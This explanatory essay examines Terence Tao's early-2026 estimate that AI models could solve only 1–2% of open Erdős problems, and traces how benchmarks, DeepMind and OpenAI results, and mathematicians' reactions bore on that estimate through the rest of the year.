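| Flagged | Not reviewed, but someone has drawn attention to it |
| Incorrect | Contains a mistake or invalid reasoning |
| Technicality | Answers the wording but not the intended problem |
| Trivial | Follows at once from known remarks or standard results |
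| Partial | Makes some real progress, far short of a solution |
| Plausible | Looks promising but is incomplete or unverified |
| Accepted | Verified as correct, with a citation |
| Known | Reproduces a known result or counterexample |

The answer a = b = n to the faulty version of #728 would be a "technicality", and Barreto's Christmas solution to #333 would be "known". The solution to #281 is harder to label. A reviewer could reasonably have accepted it on 17 January and changed the label to "known" two days later, although the model's proof differs from the older one. Anyone calculating a success rate has to decide which labels count as successes and how to treat unreviewed attempts.

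Tao did not give the counts behind his "percentage point or two", or say which labels he had included. He also did not discuss the prompts, which can affect the results, as Barreto and Price found when they began to word problems as if they were easier. And because anyone can contribute to the database, people may still be more likely to submit attempts that look promising. The figure is best taken as a rough order of magnitude, but it is still far better than a guess from social media, where the failures are missing altogether.

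The bias continued after January, and Tao returned to it in his lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the lecture and describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, the most impressive results have since come from inside AI companies, which have disclosed little about the experiments behind them.

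### Google DeepMind's sweep of 700 problems

The December sweep by Feng and colleagues is a better check on Tao's figure because it covered all 700 problems then marked open. A component of their agent Aletheia that checks proofs written in ordinary language marked 212 of the answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, quickly narrowed these to 27, which experts then examined closely.

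Of the 200 answers that the team could mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed. The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the other 63:

| Answers counted as successes | Number | Share of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Of those 13, argued by Aletheia and not found in the literature search it ran | 8 | 1.1% |
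| Of those 8, apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |
| Of those 4, complete solutions | 2 | 0.3% |

These figures are from the version of 5 February 2026. By then, further work on the literature had reduced the number of apparently new solutions from five to four. A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), also uses four.

Tao's estimate of one or two percent fits both the 13 meaningful answers and the 8 for which Aletheia produced its own argument, but it is too high if only new results from this one sweep count. However, people did not grade the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker rejected, and some may have been correct.

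Including other people's results brings the total for new solutions closer to Tao's range. Feng and colleagues also list the novel autonomous results they knew of from any source. By early February there were ten, two of them partial, and six were not among Aletheia's own results, including #281 and #728. Ten out of 700 is 1.4 percent, but #401, #728 and #729 are closely related, so the ten are not all independent achievements.

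The study also supports Tao's explanation for the successes. Feng and colleagues say the problems they resolved had stayed open because of "obscurity rather than difficulty". An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers #1089, though its authors apparently did not realise they had settled an Erdős problem. Problem #652 follows immediately from known results. The team believed that none of the four new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. They thought the right expert could easily have resolved any of the problems, except perhaps #1051.

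Even correctness was not always clear. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original answer to #1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought a step labeled "standard" was too loose, and they could not settle the disagreement. In the paper, the team used the answer from another run.

Tao had advised Feng and colleagues to give prominence to the failures. They add that people who say AI is accelerating science usually count the time it saves when it succeeds, but leave out the time experts spend checking wrong answers and searching for earlier solutions. That search was the longest and hardest part of their own project. Tao's phrase "cheap wins", from February, fits the work of getting an answer from a model much better than the work of finding out whether the answer is correct and new.

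### Nine of 353 in May

In May, Google DeepMind published a second large test in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026). The team ran a new system, AlphaProof Nexus, on all 353 statements of open Erdős problems that volunteers and DeepMind staff had put into Lean. A language model drafts a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the draft. The full version also ranks competing drafts and passes smaller steps to AlphaProof, a specialised theorem prover. Because Lean checks the result, experts did not have to read hundreds of flawed proofs as they had in December.

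The system proved 9 of the 353 statements, or 2.5 percent. This is slightly above Tao's figure, but Tao was estimating the share of problems, and some problems have several parts or variants. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine statements belong to only seven problems. They consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved: #26, #125, #152 and #846. A fifth, #741, is marked solved on Bloom's site, although its first part depends on what "density" means. The other two remain open, since the system settled only two of the three parts of #12 and a variant of #138. Five solved problems would be 1.4 percent of 353, though the true percentage is somewhat higher because the 353 statements cover fewer than 353 problems.

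Not all of the successes came from the neglected part of the list, so obscurity can't be the whole explanation. Erdős and András Sárközy posed #12 in 1970, and mathematicians had worked on it in several later papers. The problem is how many members up to N an infinite set of positive integers can have if no member divides the sum of two larger members. Tsoukalas and colleagues' system built such a set by joining widely separated blocks of integers.

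The failures resemble Tao's picture of machines that cannot stop halfway up a wall. In a sample of unsuccessful attempts, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the system often based its proof on an unproved lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. Telling it not to do this did not help. In other attempts, it relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. They concluded that most Erdős problems remained out of reach.

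They put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, excluding the cost of finding out which problems the system could solve. If each of the 353 runs had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine proofs.

The same team tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a reference work on sequences and their known or suspected properties. The system proved 44, or 9 percent. In August, *OEIS Open* (2026) reported a test of general-purpose models on the same conjectures, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 percent, GPT-5.5 resolved 26 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash resolved 22 percent. The conjectures are of uncertain importance, and success on them is weak evidence about the Erdős problems. But the highest rate on this fixed set had more than tripled in about three months, so a percentage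 from January 2026 applies only to the tools available then.

### Whether the problems were easy beforehand

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought even less of the open problems that AI had solved than Tao did. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, he said they were about as hard as a middling or easier problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a strong school student or undergraduate might solve in a couple of hours. This is almost literally true of #397, the variant of a Chinese olympiad selection question. The comparison fits #281 less well, because its proof uses measure theory that olympiad contestants do not need to know.

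Litt also warned that people often judge a problem's difficulty by looking at the finished proof, so once a model has produced one, they can always decide that the problem was not so hard after all. He called this "goalpost moving". Taken to the extreme, it would make Tao's view impossible to refute, because any problem AI solved would count as easy just because AI had solved it.

Some problems seemed easy only after they were solved. One mathematician on the #124 thread remembered thinking briefly about that problem and missing the connection that solved it, though the connection now seemed obvious. The short older route to #281 is another example.

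The hindsight objection applies only to the explanation that AI's successes came from an easy and neglected part of the list. It does not affect the percentage itself, because AI failed on the great majority of the problems it tried in the two DeepMind tests.

Some of the evidence for that explanation does not depend on hindsight. Most of the solved problems had hardly any papers about them, which anyone could have checked before a model solved them. Pomerance's quick adaptation of his old argument to #728 also supports the explanation, although he had the advantage of knowing that a proof existed. The evidence is weaker for #281, because Tao judged that problem only after reading a solution.

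In these discussions, "easy" usually means easy for the right expert, who had probably never tried #281. It is a separate question whether a model can also solve problems that the right experts have tried and failed to solve. To answer it without hindsight, someone has to judge the difficulty before models attempt the problems, as Bloom did in 2026 when he chose 68 problems for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark.

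## February to December 2026: harder problems and Tao's later views

On 17 January, Tao wrote that a problem of median difficulty on Bloom's list was still beyond AI's reach. He described the models similarly in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published on 13 April. He told the magazine that they were "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit", but cautioned that the results were "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". The same day, Liam Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that specialists had been stuck on for years.

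### Problem #1196

A set of whole numbers greater than 1 is "primitive" if no member divides another, as in {4, 6, 9}. In 1935 Erdős proved that, for every primitive set, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a is at most some fixed constant. In 1966 he, Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured what is now problem #1196: if every member is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an amount that shrinks to 0 as x grows.

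Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, had proved in 2022 that the primes have the highest score of any primitive set, about 1.64. For sets of large numbers, he lowered the bound to about 1.40. Scientific American reports that he then got stuck, like everyone before him. Price knew none of this when he gave ChatGPT the problem in a single prompt. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up as a paper. It proved the conjecture, showing that the score exceeds 1 by at most a constant multiple of 1/log x.

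*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto et al., 2026), whose co-authors include Tao, Lichtman and Price, explains the method, which uses a random walk from a number down through its divisors. Each step divides the current number n by one of its prime-power divisors, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p/log n. From 12, the walk goes to 6 or 3 with probability 28 percent each, and to 4 with probability 44 percent. The probabilities always add up to 1 because the logarithms of a number's prime factors, counted with repetition, add up to the logarithm of the number. The weights log p are values of the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes.

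Every number on such a walk divides the ones before it, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. A stream of these walks can be arranged so that an amount of about 1/(n log n) passes through each number n. The total amount that drops from x or above to below x is then about 1. If all the members of a primitive set are at least x, everything that passes through a member later drops below x, and nothing passes through two members. The set's score, which is the sum of the amounts passing through its members, is therefore at most about 1.

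Specialists had in effect been using a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor, so 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. This walk is implicit in Erdős's 1935 paper and in much of the later work. Lichtman had noticed that the corresponding conjecture for the sets best suited to this walk is false, by a factor of about 1.78. In hindsight, that was a reason to try another walk. Tao said that the people who looked at the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman compared the proof to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*).

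It is unclear how the model found its walk. In the forum thread archived with Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, one participant thought the model had been "lucky", since similar walks do not lead so directly to the result. Another saw a good mathematical reason for this walk to work, but still suspected some luck in finding it. OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's reasoning, and the von Mangoldt function does not appear in this one. The model tried the right general approach early, dropped it, looked for counterexamples and then came back to it.

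As with #281, there was one prompt and the conversation was public. Several papers since 1993 had made partial progress towards #1196, whereas nobody knows how many people had tried #281. The proof of #1196 is also clearly more novel. GPT-5.2 Pro solved #281 with a variant of a standard method, and the result already followed from two old theorems. No earlier proof of #1196 has been found, and Alexeev and colleagues think that people had overlooked the method since 1935, although its ingredients were familiar.

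The proof of #1196 also led to further results. In a similar autonomous run, GPT-5.4 Pro proved #1217, about long chains in which each number divides the next. That result builds on a theorem from the 1936 paper by Davenport and Erdős that also supplied half of the older proof of #281. With some help from the models, Alexeev and colleagues then settled a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long seen as a master theorem for the subject. Daniel Litt, who had been unimpressed by the earlier AI solutions, called #1196 "reasonably interesting", and Tao said its long-term significance was still unclear.

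Physics World reports that Lichtman called the argument a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea of a book in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. But he also told Scientific American that the model's raw text was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant, which Price could not have done himself.

Tao thought #1196 was "maybe easier than expected", so its solution did not quite refute his claim about the median. He was again judging a problem's difficulty after seeing a solution, but this time there were published attempts to weigh against his view.

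### The unit distance conjecture

There is no such doubt about problem #90, the unit distance conjecture. Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, nearly every point has four neighbours at distance 1, which makes about 2n pairs. With spacing 1/5, nearly every point has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5², and there are about 6n pairs. Better choices of spacing give more, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement gives many more pairs than these grids, and mathematicians generally believed him.

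On 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. OpenAI also released a companion paper in which nine mathematicians commented on the proof. Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted it to the Annals of Mathematics, one of the most selective journals, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation", and that "No previous AI-generated proof has come close to that." Jacob Tsimerman called the construction "intimidating". Tsimerman left academia for an AI company two months later, but Gowers's judgement is hard to dismiss as promotion because he compared the proof with a standard that other mathematicians know well.

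Tao had supposed that #281 stayed open because the right specialists had not looked at it. That explanation fails for #90, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe as a famous problem with numerous papers and partial results. They call the solutions to #90 and two other well-known problems, #146 and #183, a "watershed moment". The unit distance proof was also new in substance, because it disproved a conjecture that most experts had thought true. Within weeks, people had substantially improved the result. Bloom and three colleagues then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

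The evidence about how the model solved #90 is weaker than the evidence for #281. Anyone with a subscription could give Somani's prompt to GPT-5.2 Pro, but nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that solved #90. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying it had evaluated a general-purpose model "on a collection of Erdős problems", a statement that doesn't specify how large the collection was or how often the model failed.

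After this, the January claim no longer held in its plain sense, because a model had solved a problem far above the median difficulty. Solving one very hard problem does not show that a model can solve half of the list, since the problems people find hardest are not always the hardest for models. Determining the range of problems AI could solve also required counting its failures.

### Tao's objections to the evidence

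Tao took this up at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, in a lecture he later published as *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He asked his audience to assume that AI would soon manage a reasonable fraction of research tasks, and spent most of the lecture on what mathematicians should do then. But he complained that most of the evidence had "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Reporting bias was still a problem, as it had been in January. Companies and users often left out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help, and it was often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

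The proof of #281 does fairly well by these standards, thanks to the shared conversation, though the number of other attempts is unknown.

On 1 August, just after the congress, OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three Erdős problems. The company said each result cost under $2,000. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

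Tao thought more highly of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute research problems they have solved but never posted online. For the second batch of ten problems, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, using models publicly available on 28 May, and experts refereed the answers. Seven problems received at least one passing solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This design rules out selective reporting and copying from the literature. However, as Adamczewski and Bloom note, the contributors had already found short proofs of all these problems, so success on them is only weak evidence that AI can solve problems that everyone has failed to solve.

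### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős partly in response to Tao's lecture. Bloom had previously criticised using his whole list as a benchmark. In August he went through the 652 open problems and picked those he considered most difficult and interesting. Each solution had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. He admits that the choice is personal and leans towards his favourite topics.

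The result is 68 conjectures from 65 problems. A model has to prove or disprove each of them in Lean, in one attempt, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A program called Comparator then checks that the model has proved exactly the given statement and added no assumptions. Volunteers, DeepMind staff and AI tools wrote the Lean statements, and Bloom reviewed the AI-written ones to avoid the kind of mismatch that had made #124 easy.

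Epoch AI published the first scores on 1 September. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3 percent. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none, as did Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The GPT-6 Astra run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Over all attempts, it solved five:

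| Problem | Question | Answer | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| #1 | How small can the largest of n numbers be if no two subsets have the same sum? | Smaller than Erdős conjectured | 2 of 4 |
| #74 | Can a graph need infinitely many colours if each finite part is very close to needing only two? | Not if the parts are close enough | 6 of 6 |
| #126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n numbers? | At least a constant multiple of √n | 4 of 4 |
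| #548 | Must a graph with enough edges contain every tree of a given size? | Yes, with the conjectured number of edges | 1 of 3 |
| #571 | Do certain limits on the edges of a graph grow at every rational rate from 1 up to 2? | Yes | 1 of 3 |

Problem #1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of positive integers whose subsets all have different sums. For example, the 16 subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have 16 different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

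These results are relevant to Litt's worry that people call a problem easy once a model has solved it. Bloom had named his problems as hard beforehand, and mathematicians had worked on most of them for decades. Yet he found the proof of #548, a conjecture from 1962, which works by counting the orderings of a graph's points in two ways, "surprisingly short and elegant". A short proof is therefore poor evidence that a problem was easy, and this applies to the judgements of #281 too.

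The 3 percent probably understates what the model could prove in prose. OpenAI's proof of the unit distance result is 18 pages long, but the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relies on a deep theorem missing from Lean's library. A model could find such a proof within the budget and still score nothing. But extra money did not help with most of the problems. The additional attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, and 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures all failed.

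### From five to seventeen

The failures were soon out of date. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, released 722 AI-generated papers in 372 groups. The papers included solutions to many of the FrontierMath Erdős problems. By 29 October, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, and the number was unchanged on 23 November.

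That is a quarter of the problems, but it isn't comparable to the 3 percent, because the 17 include solutions by anyone, with or without AI, in Lean or in prose, whatever they cost. Epoch AI updates the list by hand, so some solutions may be missing.

This time OpenAI at least gave the number of problems it tried. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved, or about 6 percent of the 4,000. A complete Lean certificate accompanied 42 percent of the results. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, but OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs. The release therefore answered Tao's objection about failures much better than his objection about human help.

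The most admired result was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the primes. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude, on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

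### What became of the January estimate

Tao's figure of one or two percent, and his remark that the successes were mostly among the easier problems, applied to the tools available in January. Both were reasonable then but wrong by the autumn. The same is true of the tradeoff he described on 14 January, in which solutions entirely from AI were short and mostly standard. GPT-5.4 Pro's proof of #1196 was short, but its method was new to the subject, and the model found it alone.

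His reasons for caution have held up better. A success rate still depends on which problems people try, how many attempts they make and what they count as a solution. The 3 percent, the 6 percent and the 17 out of 68 come from different problems under different rules, so they don't form a trend. A problem's age doesn't show how much effort people have put into solving it, and someone still has to search for earlier solutions.

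The full list has also shrunk surprisingly little, from 652 open problems in August to 645 in a snapshot from 17 October, though the site may not yet include the results from OpenAI's release. AI companies have an obvious reason to concentrate on famous problems, so there may be easy ones that nobody has tried with a current model.

In his October slides, *Math 2.0* (2026), Tao accepted that people can now get solutions to many problems once thought difficult, often without any expertise of their own, but maintained that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved "even with massive computational expenditure". This is true but weaker than his January claim. The frontier moves whenever someone solves a problem, so it will contain unsolved problems however good the models become.

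### What Tao thought a solution was for

Tao's main concern had by then moved from what AI can solve to what mathematicians gain from a solution. In February he compared AI to a helicopter that takes people straight to their destination, so they miss the journey. In a keynote at Stanford, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, he listed what people normally gain by working through a problem themselves. They learn how a proof connects to earlier work, which steps are difficult, which techniques might be useful elsewhere and what to ask next, and they become better at solving problems. Nobody had needed to state these goals, because anyone who solved a problem by hand achieved some of them automatically.

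By the spring there was also a backlog of solutions that nobody had checked. In March, Tao discussed AI with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and a summary from OpenAI (2026) mentions the promise of AI for neglected problems "especially when verification is strong". Verification on Bloom's site was often not strong. Tao wrote in the essay based on his July lecture that the site had dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to vouch for the proof, and some of the people who submitted them had said they were not qualified to do so.

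Lean can clear part of this backlog, but Tao did not think that was enough. Someone still has to explain a verified proof clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb it, and the important results should eventually reach textbooks in their most natural form. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that people should not publish a result, even a computer-verified one, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. Tao could have given such a talk on the solution to #281, since he had restated the argument in his own terms within a day or so, but it is less clear that the person who typed the prompt could have.

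He had also become warier of AI-written explanations. In January, writing about #728, he was most excited by the ability to produce and revise expositions quickly. In the August essay he warned that a proof can be "too slickly written". When people write up a hard step, they tend to leave signs of the difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, from which a reader can see where to slow down. AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at length and cover the new idea only briefly.

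According to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize, on 8 September. Three days later, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could solve major problems in many fields, but objected to companies treating these problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also criticized rushed announcements that fail to credit earlier work.

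That month Tao warned that good open problems were being used up. In the declaration, the medallists wrote that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". Mathematicians often give students a problem to build their skills, and a whole community can develop new methods while working on a famous problem. Once a model's answer is published, the problem is much less useful for either purpose.

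Tao also says in his October slides that the supply of mathematical problems is infinite. Both claims can be true because it takes time to discover that a problem is both approachable and worth solving. Erdős was famous for being unusually good at this, but models can now solve such problems faster than people find them. The loss is still easy to overstate, since the unit distance proof gave Bloom and his colleagues a technique for a different problem, and #1196 led to an eight-person collaboration and several new theorems.

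Tao did not want mathematicians to reject AI. In the Simons Foundation's report on the July lecture, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026), he says that they, not "external actors", should decide where to use it. By late summer he had stepped away from the Erdős problem community to focus on his own work.

### Those who welcome the change

Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, is more hopeful. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026), he argues that the attention to machine-made proofs obscures a broader view of what AI can do for mathematics. In *The Future of Mathematics* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, he describes mathematicians' responses on blogs as "generally positive and encouraging", even though they expected their daily work to change.

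He published that on 5 October, the day before OpenAI's large release. Afterwards, The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) found mathematicians divided between excitement and alarm, with particular concern for graduate students. Many of the short statements in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) express both. Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise his own trick of replacing a geometric object with one from ergodic theory in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". As with #281, a model had used ergodic theory where specialists had not thought to use it.

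The tools speed up the work for some professionals. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told Quanta Magazine in April that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI and called this "the beginning of the new way we will do mathematics". Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, has stopped trying because "there is no point anymore". He still expects many, perhaps most, good mathematicians to use AI.

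Amateurs have gained the most obvious new opportunities. Price, who has no advanced training, is now a co-author with Tao. Wouter van Doorn says that AI deserves most of the credit for many of his recent papers, because the ideas were not his. He takes an idea from a model, tries to understand it, and then simplifies and generalises it, which is close to the work that Tao wants more mathematicians to do. He doesn't mind that the models are better at mathematics than he is. He told Quanta that people who like playing the piano don't hire a machine to play it for them. He used to struggle with problems alone in his room, but now people write to him inviting him to think about one with them.
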